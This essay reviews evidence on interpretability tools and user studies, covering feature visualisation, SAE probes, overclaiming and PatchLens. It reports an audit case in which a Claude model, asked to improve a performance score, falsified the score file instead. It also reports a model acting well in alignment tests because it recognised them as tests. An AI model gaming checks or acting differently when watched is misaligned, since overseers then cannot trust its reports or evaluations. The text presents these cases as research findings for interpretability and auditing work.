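People start using interpretability tools while the tools are still changing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which summarizes the Jacobian lens research, was released with open-source code and an interactive demonstration. It also applies the lens to a scenario from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" while the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. Anthropic reads "realistic" as a likely sign that the model wanted the false data to look plausible. That may be right, but another auditor might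 think the model was weighing up what score the system could realistically reach. A user study can measure whether auditors agree on such readings, and the answer matters as soon as anyone relies on the lens to judge a model. Because the lens was public from the first day, there is little time to run such a study before people start using it.

A usable criterion of maturity would have to be one that an outsider could check. For a controlled study, it might contain the following:

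- **Scope.** The team names the version, the task and the intended users. A lens might be ready for researchers tracing one-word concepts through the middle layers and unready for everything else.
- **Stable readings.** Barez and colleagues suggest training a method several times from different random starting points, comparing each pair of results and averaging the agreement. If three SAEs agree with one another at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.7. They propose a similar check with reworded prompts.
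- **Rate of change.** The team expects the method and the main display to last longer than the study will take, and can point to past releases in support.
- **Working order.** Most of a handful of intended users, say four out of five, can carry out the basic operations without help.
- **A deadline.** The study goes ahead on a fixed date, or when someone first relies on the tool in deciding whether to release a model, even if the tool has missed the other conditions.

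The thresholds would be partly arbitrary. Barez and colleagues admit this about their own framework and say that such cut-offs need calibrating against evidence. But critics can dispute a published threshold of 0.7 and propose a better one, which they can't do with a feeling that the tool isn't ready. The deadline is there because of Buxton's law. Without it, a team could keep failing its own conditions indefinitely.

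The working-order condition is also an argument against banning all user studies until the tools mature. The only way to find out whether four out of five auditors can operate a tool is to have five auditors try it. That is a formative study, so a complete ban would prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to lift it.

The Jacobian lens might already be close to meeting this standard for a narrow use. Its results changed little when Gurnee and colleagues varied how they computed it, and it beat the other two lenses even when averaged over as few as ten prompts. Its grid display has existed since 2020. The quickest remaining check would be to give five auditors the grid and a one-word concept to find.

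## Have early user studies caught dead ends?

One reply to the objection is that an early user study can save researchers from spending years on a method that helps nobody. Feature visualisation and SAEs both have long enough records to check this. Researchers used feature visualisation for more than a decade before anyone measured whether it helped people predict what units inside a model respond to, and it turned out to help less than a much simpler alternative. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its mind about SAEs within about two years, but the tests that persuaded it involved no users.

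### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation tries to show what a unit inside a vision model responds to. A unit here is one of the model's internal detectors, and its activation is a single number for each image. The method looks for an image that makes this number as large as possible. In simplified form, it starts with random noise and repeats the step

*x* ← *x* + *η*∇*a*(*x*)

where *x* is the image's pixel values, *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation and *η* is a small step size. The gradient ∇*a*(*x*) gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the activation. After many steps, the noise may turn into a pattern of eyes or fur. The plain procedure produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that push it towards more natural-looking ones.

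An easier way to learn about a unit is to run many photographs through the model and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Supporters of feature visualisation thought synthetic images would be more precise. A dog's eye nearly always appears with a dog's face, so photographs may not show which of the two the unit detects. A synthetic image should contain only the part the unit detects.

Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualization in 2009, others refined it, and a 2017 version by Olah and colleagues became popular. The first test of whether the images it produces help people predict the behaviour of units inside a network came eleven years after the method's introduction, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Ten participants had to say which of two new photographs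 would strongly activate a unit. Except in a control condition with no reference images, they first saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. These references were either synthetic images or photographs.

Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had included the photographs as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. That experiment also found no significant difference between lay participants and people familiar with vision models, though the group may have been too small to reveal a modest one. The task required only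 visual matching, so expertise had little chance to matter.

The comparison may seem unfair, because participants judging photographs got photographs as a guide. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how models treat natural images. That is a good answer for someone auditing a model, but the experiment did not test whether synthetic images have their supposed advantage of separating the eye from the face.

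Reviewers and audience members raised the question of what causes a unit to respond, and the team designed a second study around it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. They used a grey or coloured square to hide the most important patch for the unit in one copy and the least important patch in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that would still activate the unit strongly. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, people who see them should do best.

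Synthetic images helped participants about as much as other images did. The study recruited 323 crowd workers and compared five groups of 50, which were given different kinds of reference images or none. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of image, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, which requires no references, scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so inattentive participants do not explain the result.

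Both studies used a single vision model. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the matching task with nine models and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images. The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models, using test photographs that activated the unit strongly or weakly but not extremely so. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with photographs, so even photographs give only a limited idea of what a unit does.

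| Study | Participants | Task | No references | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | Pick the photograph that activates the unit | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | Same | Not reported here | 72% | 91% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 323 | Pick the copy that still activates the unit | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |
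| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1,900 | Same as in 2020, nine models | Not tested | Below photographs | About 80% |

People learned something about a unit from synthetic images, and in the 2020 study they learned a good deal, so "dead end" is too strong a description of these results. But synthetic images took more effort to make than photographs and were never clearly more useful. A researcher who wants to know how a unit responds to natural images should look at photographs first.

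### Would an earlier test have helped?

A defender of the objection could say that the 2020 study came at the right time. It tested a refined version of the method, so nobody could blame the result on the noisy pictures of 2009. An early study would have tested those pictures, and its result would have been much harder to interpret.

But anyone with a trained model and a set of photographs could have used the baseline from the start. Researchers would have learned from an early study which alternative their refinements had to beat. Instead, they spent years making the images look better, and Zimmermann and colleagues observe that experiments on whether the images helped people came only after that work had matured. Even the best-looking version did worse than the baseline. An early result would have correctly favored the baseline, though we can't know whether it would have changed anyone's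 plans.

Testing earlier would also have been cheap for a team that spends months refining a visualisation. The 2023 study estimates that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, the model used in the earlier studies, would take about 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The researchers instead sampled 84 units for each combination of model and kind of image, and collected 30 responses per unit. At the same price, each set of 2,520 responses would cost about $300, not counting responses that fail quality checks.

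The method remained in use after the first two studies, and in 2023 Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel still counted synthetic images and photographs as the two best and most widely used ways to explain single units. Interpretability research has since concentrated on language models, where the method does not transfer directly because it relies on changing pixels in small steps, which isn't possible with words. The photograph baseline has been easier to adapt. To label an SAE feature, researchers commonly give a language model the passages that activate the feature most, along with weaker and inactive examples for comparison, and ask it to describe what the activating passages have in common. This is close to what the human participants did with photographs, although nothing suggests that the user studies inspired it.

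### How DeepMind changed its mind about SAEs

Researchers tested SAEs on practical tasks much sooner. In 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and study their basic properties. The team hoped that SAEs would break any activation into parts that people could understand. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few active features.

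Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, expresses regret about this period. The team found SAE designs that reconstructed activations better, but it did not know how good the reconstruction had to be for SAEs to be useful. The team says it learned little about its original hope in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, and far more once it turned to proxy tasks, which measured whether SAEs helped with something other than interpretability.

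One of these tasks used probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests for a property, such as harmful intent. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds the results and gives a positive result if the total is high enough. Because it can use every number in the activation, it might learn incidental patterns in the training data. An SAE probe does the same calculation with a few SAE features. The team expected it to work better on unfamiliar data, because a probe built on features for danger and violence should ignore incidental patterns in punctuation.

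Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported the test in 2025. They used 4,046 prompts to train probes on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then tried the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some contained new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous-sounding text.

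The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. An SAE probe with about twenty features fit them and did well on familiar test prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

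One cause was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. Extra training on chat data closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe.

Because a single task might suit SAEs badly, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players' names. It simulated a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe, keeps whichever does best on validation data and uses it on new examples, and it compared results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and including SAE probes would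 have slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes brought no overall gain when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as text in another language, the ordinary probe generally did better.

The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about this research, reports that promising SAE results initially "tricked" the researchers, but the gains disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. A weak baseline would have encouraged them to continue.

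Smith and colleagues gave up on SAEs because of more than one experiment. They call their own probing results disheartening but not enough to change course, and they also cite other groups' failed attempts to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. Google DeepMind also cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly in its alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one.

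The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for. In one case, SAE features revealed a flaw in the team's data. The harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could score well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They fixed the data before comparing the probes. This fix also helped the linear probe, so the published comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

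This episode is evidence for early testing, but only weak evidence for early testing on users. The probes could be tested without users, and running them on thousands of prompts gave a clearer answer than a study with twenty auditors could have.

### What people could have added

A user study in 2024 might even have misled the team. Auditors could have rated an SAE browser highly for usability although its features failed to generalise, and that rating would have encouraged the team to overinvest in SAEs, as a good reconstruction score would.

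But probing experiments leave out the people interpretable features are supposed to help. Sam Marks, who had worked on using SAE features to remove bias from a classifier, raised this point in a published exchange with the team. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers work better when they rely on few concepts. He would accept a version in which people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features.

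A member of the team replied that its views had shifted because of several failed tasks and known defects, not just probing. The team member also argued that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that the large gap suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The results are good evidence against using SAEs as automatic classifiers, but much weaker evidence about what a person can do with the features.

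Kantamneni and colleagues came close to the experiment Marks wanted, but used a language model in place of a human. Their SAE probe for whether an English sentence mentions a living room relied partly on a feature for objects used in scientific experiments. The language model ranked features by relevance, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the score on altered examples by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for another. On a third task, about whether a historical figure was a politician, the probe seemed to need all eight features.

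A user study could have put auditors in that role, or tested the use for which SAEs seem most promising. For instance, researchers could give forty auditors a dataset with a hidden flaw like the missing question marks. Half would see the SAE features that differ most between harmful and harmless prompts, and half would see the texts to which a linear probe responds most strongly. The researchers would count how many in each group find the flaw within half an hour. The second group is essential because Kantamneni's team found that simpler methods could expose similar flaws. But in both teams, the researchers themselves looked for the flaws, so the results don't show which method would work better for an outside auditor.

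### Curiosity and the two-week limit

Proxy tasks have drawbacks too. Google DeepMind warns that researchers can become too good at the proxy. In its example, a lie detector that only catches models that openly write that they should lie could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how the task might differ from the real goal.

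A deeper criticism is that practical tests reward quick gains and penalise basic science. A reader of DeepMind's post argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. These examples, like Sketchpad, were chosen because they succeeded. But if a few discoveries account for most of a field's value, a rule that occasionally prevents one could do more harm than many wasted projects.

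DeepMind's team concedes that this may be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. The team recommends a time limit on exploration. A researcher follows an interesting question freely for a set period, ideally about two weeks, and then looks for a task that would show whether the insight is real. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change to the model, and the researcher may choose it after seeing the results. If no suitable task turns up, the team recommends at most one extension, also with a time limit. It also describes the limit less strictly, as a point to decide deliberately whether to continue, and allows longer periods for slow work such as developing new model architectures.

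The strict version would have threatened a project that the DeepMind team praises. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to it, which suggested practical tests, such as whether strengthening it makes the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with proxy tasks. It attributes the success partly to the group's good judgement and early access to new models, advantages that most researchers lack. That explanation is plausible, but the team gives no figures on how many good ideas a two-week limit would cut short.

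The gentler version suits user studies better, because few teams can recruit participants and run a controlled study in two weeks. DeepMind also advises researchers to talk to someone outside the project when the time is up. An auditor who might use the tool would be a good choice.

### Has a method failed early and succeeded later?

There seems to be no documented case of an interpretability method that did badly in an early user test, lost support and later proved valuable. Such a case would make the objection much stronger.

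The two closest cases don't show a user study leading researchers to reject a useful method by mistake. In the 2023 vision study, synthetic images helped people significantly more when they came from a model trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs than when they came from its standard version. A different model can therefore improve a method's results, but photographs still helped far more. SAEs did poorly as probes and better as a source of hypotheses, but the poor results came from automatic tests. The same researchers also reported both findings together, so nobody had to rediscover SAEs after a mistaken rejection.

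The lack of a case where an early test wrongly ended work on a method is weak evidence that early tests are harmless. Researchers have tested few interpretability methods on people soon after inventing them, so there have been few chances for such a mistake. If everyone abandons a method after a bad study, nobody will learn that the study was wrong. The other side also lacks an example, since neither history contains an early user study that stopped a line of research before people wasted years on it.

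Better evidence would require researchers to test a dozen new methods on users within months of publication, keep developing all of them whatever the results, and repeat the tests two years later. If most of the methods that did poorly at first still did poorly, funders could give early results more weight. If several had become useful, that would support waiting to run user tests, a position that currently lacks examples.

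## Do user studies expose overclaiming, or add to it?

The second reply to the objection is that early user studies can expose overclaiming. A team can call its tool interpretable without ever watching an outsider use it, but if a study shows that people misread the tool or gain nothing from it, the team has to claim less. However, a badly designed study can add to overclaiming, because readers may give a weak tool more credit once they hear that people have tried it.

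### Three claims in one word

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked students to predict the output of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave a positive label to a review that called a film "bittersweet". Anchor, an explanation method that looks for rules that hold with high probability, produced the rule that similar reviews containing "bittersweet" will probably get a positive label. When the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and edited a few other words, the model switched to negative. Students who had seen an explanation from Anchor or another method predicted the switch in only 7 of 13 answers, and no method improved on their earlier accuracy for this review.

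The rule may have been true of the model, and a student could have understood it perfectly, but it didn't help because it didn't cover reviews without the word. Papers that call a method interpretable often don't distinguish between claims that its explanations are true, understandable, and helpful.

| Claim | Applied to the "bittersweet" rule | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is faithful to the model | The model usually labels similar reviews with this word positive | Run the model on many such reviews |
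| People understand the output | Readers know that the rule covers only reviews with this word | Ask readers which new reviews the rule covers |
| The output helps people do something | Readers predict the model better with the rule than without it | Compare predictions with and without the rule |

A user study can test whether people understand a tool's output and whether it helps them. It is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because participants usually can't check this and may judge the explanation by how plausible it sounds. If an explanation helps people predict the model's behavior, that is indirect evidence that it is faithful. If it doesn't help, it could be false, confusing or irrelevant to the task.

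Faithfulness is the claim researchers most often say they have tested. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, including many on SAEs and mechanistic interpretability. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The percentages are approximate because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

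### Confidence without understanding

The best-known user studies of overclaiming tested older methods, which mostly explain a prediction through the model's inputs or training data. Their results therefore don't establish whether claims about SAEs or the Jacobian lens are overstated.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two interpretability tools. SHAP gives each input a score for its share of a prediction. The other builds a generalized additive model (GAM), a model simple enough that each input's effect can be plotted separately. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into a task in which eleven participants examined a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

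For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing data. The model's predictions then spiked at 38. Only four of the eleven participants noticed a problem, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as noticing. One participant wrote of the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

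The study shows that participants were too confident. In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, no more than 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant on any one type of chart. Some trusted the tools simply because they were public and popular. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. All these participants worked with machine learning, so the results don't come from testing lay people. Because everyone had a tool, though, the study doesn't show whether people would have found more problems without one.

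### High ratings, little help

Hase and Bansal's full experiment tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course and collected 2,166 predictions about film reviews and the same kind of census data. One test used new inputs, and the other used edited versions of familiar inputs. Each student made predictions without explanations and then repeated them with explanations from one of five methods.

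Without explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census data. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, raised accuracy on census data by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points. A method that compares an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. No other result was clear. Even these two are tentative, because the analysis included twenty comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance if no method worked. With margins this wide, the study could also have missed modest benefits.

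Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, but clearly helped with only one of them. A combination of four methods came second on census data, with a rating of 5.1, but raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that a higher rating predicted a correct answer. They could not rule out a modest link, but they could not have identified which methods worked from the ratings alone.

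### Faults that nobody had mentioned

An auditor often has to find a fault without knowing what it is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations help with this. They used spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. For instance, a model might learn to recognise a condition from a hospital's tag on an X-ray. The researchers planted such patterns in the training data, so they knew which models were faulty.

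In the user study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect the output, TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters, and influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

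| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led participants to clearly reject the faulty model without a warning, and that only TCAV did so with a warning. Unwarned participants who used SmoothGrad or TCAV did rate the faulty model a point below the sound one, which allows a kinder reading. But a one-point difference may mean little, because warned participants without explanations rated the faulty model a point above the sound one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may reveal it.

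Adebayo's team also ran automatic tests and found a problem with faithfulness. The team compared SmoothGrad's highlights on images containing a planted tag with a map that marked only the tag. On the dog-breed task, the similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.76 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that did not. A participant could therefore read the highlights correctly and still reject a sound model.

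These studies exposed overclaiming but didn't end it. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 71% of whom had used a method that scores inputs, such as SHAP or LIME. Nearly half had chosen their method partly because it was popular, and 29% because it was backed by rigorous research. About three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, but 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The survey is small, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

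### What "fewer than 1%" means

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that few papers test claims of explainability on people. The researchers worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read the 253 papers, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people.

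The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues did not score the other 18,001 papers, and their second search looked for "human" or "user" before words such as "test", "trial" and "feedback", but not before "study". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with fifty doctors". Suh's team argues that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%. Moshkovitz's team found 11% in its own sample, and Suh's team cites two earlier reviews that found user tests in about a fifth of 300 papers and in 8 of 25. These reviews covered different papers, so none gives the correct figure for the whole field. Together they support the claim that most papers include no user test, but not the claim that fewer than 1% include one.

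The figure also doesn't show how many papers overclaim, because some of the 18,254 may never have said that people would understand their method. Suh and colleagues also accept that tests on people may be unnecessary when researchers use explanations to make scientific discoveries that specialists can check directly. The 109 relevant papers that used one of the phrases about people but ran no tests on people are better evidence of overclaiming. They are still imperfect evidence, because some had only compared their results with labels that people had written.

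Some of the 128 papers that count as tested can accurately be described as including a human evaluation, but their evidence is weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. In many, researchers only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

### How a study can flatter a weak tool

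Greenberg and Buxton observed that even careful researchers tend to choose situations that suit their own technique. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much the choice of task can matter for current tools. It compares SAEs and two newer tools that describe activations in words or answer questions about them. All three had helped investigators in auditing games, where odd behaviours are planted in a model, but the paper tested them on ones that arose on their own.

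In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 answers. When the team renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. Investigators had to predict whether such an edit would change the model's behaviour, and none of the tools helped them do better than they did by reading the transcript alone. The investigators were AI agents, so the result does not show how people would do. The task may also have suited the tools badly, because they describe what an activation contains and rarely identify what causes a behaviour. Still, a paper that tests a tool only in auditing games should limit its claim to planted behaviours.

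Satisfaction ratings can make a tool look better than it is, whatever the task. In their survey, Kaur and colleagues gave about half the participants charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants rated the explanations about as reasonable as the others did, and thought the model about as ready to deploy. They also read the charts just as accurately, because Kaur and colleagues asked what the charts displayed, not whether it was true. On these measures alone, the false explanations would have scored nearly as well as the real ones.

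The participants with rearranged charts did have less confidence in the model, but they may have blamed it for a fault in the charts. In an audit, the same mistake could lead someone to reject a sound model. Similar caution applies to people's ratings of their own understanding, which PatchLens users also gave.

### Controls against persuasive explanations

Measuring performance on a task with known answers is better than asking for ratings, but a false explanation can still score well if the task has loopholes. Hase and Bansal closed several of them. For example, LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so students asked to predict the output for an input LIME had just explained could have read off the answer, even if the reasons printed beside it were invented. The researchers therefore tested students on other inputs or on edited versions of the explained ones.

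The film-review model labelled about 81% of reviews correctly, so a student who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have matched the model about 81% of the time. In the test with new inputs, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of reviews that the model had labelled correctly and incorrectly, which reduced this strategy's success rate to 50%. They also made students answer every question, so that a method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases.

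The baseline was the same set of examples without explanations, but students always saw these first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. A second group that went through the examples twice without explanations would have tested this.

An even more informative control gives some participants deliberately wrong explanations. For a similar check without users, Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on a random model and confirming that the results get worse. Suppose a team randomly assigns auditors to three groups. The first only questions the model, the second also gets an SAE browser, and the third gets the same browser with the feature labels shuffled. The table gives two invented outcomes.

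| Group | Faults found, first outcome | Faults found, second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 40% | 40% |
| Browser with real labels | 55% | 55% |
| Browser with swapped labels | 53% | 25% |

In both outcomes, the real browser beats the baseline by 15 points, so a study with only those two groups would show the same success. But in the first outcome, auditors do almost as well with wrong labels, so the benefit must come mainly from something other than accurate labels, perhaps spending longer on each text. In the second outcome, the labels matter, but auditors also follow them when they are wrong and then do worse than with no browser. Before recommending the browser, the team would need to know how often its real labels are wrong.

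The swapped labels have to be believable, or the control would test only whether auditors notice nonsense. The control also can't correct for a task that favours the tool. To address this, Lan and colleagues suggest evaluating methods on random or complete sets of data and reporting the negative cases. A team could also let someone outside the project choose the faults.

### What an untested team can honestly say

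These problems don't rule out a more modest version of the reply. If a tool is too immature to test on people, its makers shouldn't call it interpretable to people yet. A team can't skip a user study because auditors wouldn't yet understand its tool and also claim that the tool helps auditors understand a model.

This argument is sound, but it limits what a team may claim without requiring the team to run a study. Someone who wants to postpone user studies can accept the argument, make no claims about users in the meantime, and still make claims about faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues, for example, mainly criticize methods that promise to help particular people, not research on model internals that seeks only scientific understanding.

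A team might instead claim that its own members understand the model with the tool's help, but their impression that they understand it is weak evidence. Suh and colleagues cite research in which specialists were vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they had helped to design. The team could test its understanding by writing down what it expects the model to do before running it.

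An honest summary of an untested SAE browser might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> For 140 of 200 features, switching the feature off changed the model's output as the feature's label predicted. Three members of the development team wrote the labels, and nobody else has used the browser. It is unknown whether auditors would understand the labels, or whether they would find more of the model's faults by using the browser than by questioning the model.

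The first sentence makes a claim about faithfulness that other researchers could refute by repeating the experiment. From the rest, auditors learn what nobody has tested, which they would not learn from a promise of "interpretable features for safer AI". If five auditors later tried the browser and misread a third of the labels, the team could add this finding without having to withdraw anything.

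## What happens when lay people are given today's tools?

PatchLens is probably the most direct test so far of the objection's second premise, that only experts can use interpretability tools. Lincroft and colleagues tested the logit lens and activation patching with people without an AI research background in three studies, the first two of which shaped the tool. Participants in the last study were able to run experiments on a large model, but they rated the tool below the usual usability benchmark. A comparison with a rival tool was inconclusive.

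### The workshop

In the first study, thirteen philosophy graduate students at an AI summer school followed a tutorial on the logit lens and then used it to explore a question of their own. Nine of the ten who completed the workshop found signs of interesting behaviour. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The model's final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot", but several earlier layers had ranked "steward" highly.

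This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single prompt. To find out whether the model generally associates women with lower-status jobs, the student would have had to try many occupations, reverse the order of the pairs and count the results. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another student generated so many versions of a prompt that there were too many graphs to read. Most students could ask a question and write one prompt for it, but they struggled to turn the prompt into an experiment. Researchers learn to do this through training, so the workshop gives some support to the premise about expertise.

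The team changed the design because of the workshop. Some students asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows, which is what activation patching does, so the team included it alongside the lens. The team also wrote guided activities with prompts it had checked in advance, so that a beginner's first experiment would give a clear result.

The biggest change was that Lincroft's team turned PatchLens into a teaching tool, because the session had affected the students' picture of language models as well as their research questions. Most students said they understood better how language models produce text, although some who had started out confident became less so. If the team had waited for a finished research tool before involving users, it might have learned this only after building the wrong tool.

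### The pilot

Ten philosophy students from a later summer school tried the first complete version for two hours, with a worksheet and a short introduction from an instructor. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale. Their average score was 51.9, against the benchmark of 68, and individual scores ranged from 32.5 to 75. Nine scores are too few for a precise estimate, so the team took the average as a sign of trouble and used the written comments to find out what was wrong. It made four main changes:

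- Participants could not find their way around without outside help, so the team moved the worksheet's guidance into the tool as a walkthrough.
- Several had forgotten how the two techniques differed, so the team expanded the tutorial and linked explanations from each view.
- Participants could not tell what an orange highlight and a control for skipping layers were for. The team removed the highlight and added a short explanation to the control.
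- Two participants lost confidence in the tool after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The tool now cleans up such spaces automatically.

An experienced researcher might have suspected the stray space and deleted it without reporting a problem. Lay participants cannot easily tell a software fault from a strange fact about the model, so they can expose faults that experts work around.

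Two participants found the screen crowded, but the team kept the dense grid because it shows the prediction developing across all the layers at once. The complaint came up again in the final study, where 19% of PatchLens users criticised the layout or organisation, compared with 10% of those using the other tool. The team also declined a request to let users patch several places in one run, which would have made the results harder to interpret.

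### The randomised comparison

For the final study, the team recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in how language tools work. In sessions of about an hour, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, with the tool assigned at random.

Transformer Explainer was a strong baseline. It runs GPT-2 in the browser and shows how text flows through the model's components, and users can edit the text or adjust how the model picks its next word. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) reports that the tool was built for non-experts in consultation with machine-learning instructors and has explanation cards that guide users step by step. In the paper's own evaluation, the tool improved non-experts' understanding significantly more than a blog post or a video did.

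Participants then answered thirteen four-option multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, such as why a chatbot might cite a court case that does not exist. The questions covered only what participants could learn from either tool, so none were about what a patch or a reading from a middle layer shows. The study therefore measured how well PatchLens taught people about language models, not whether they could interpret its output.

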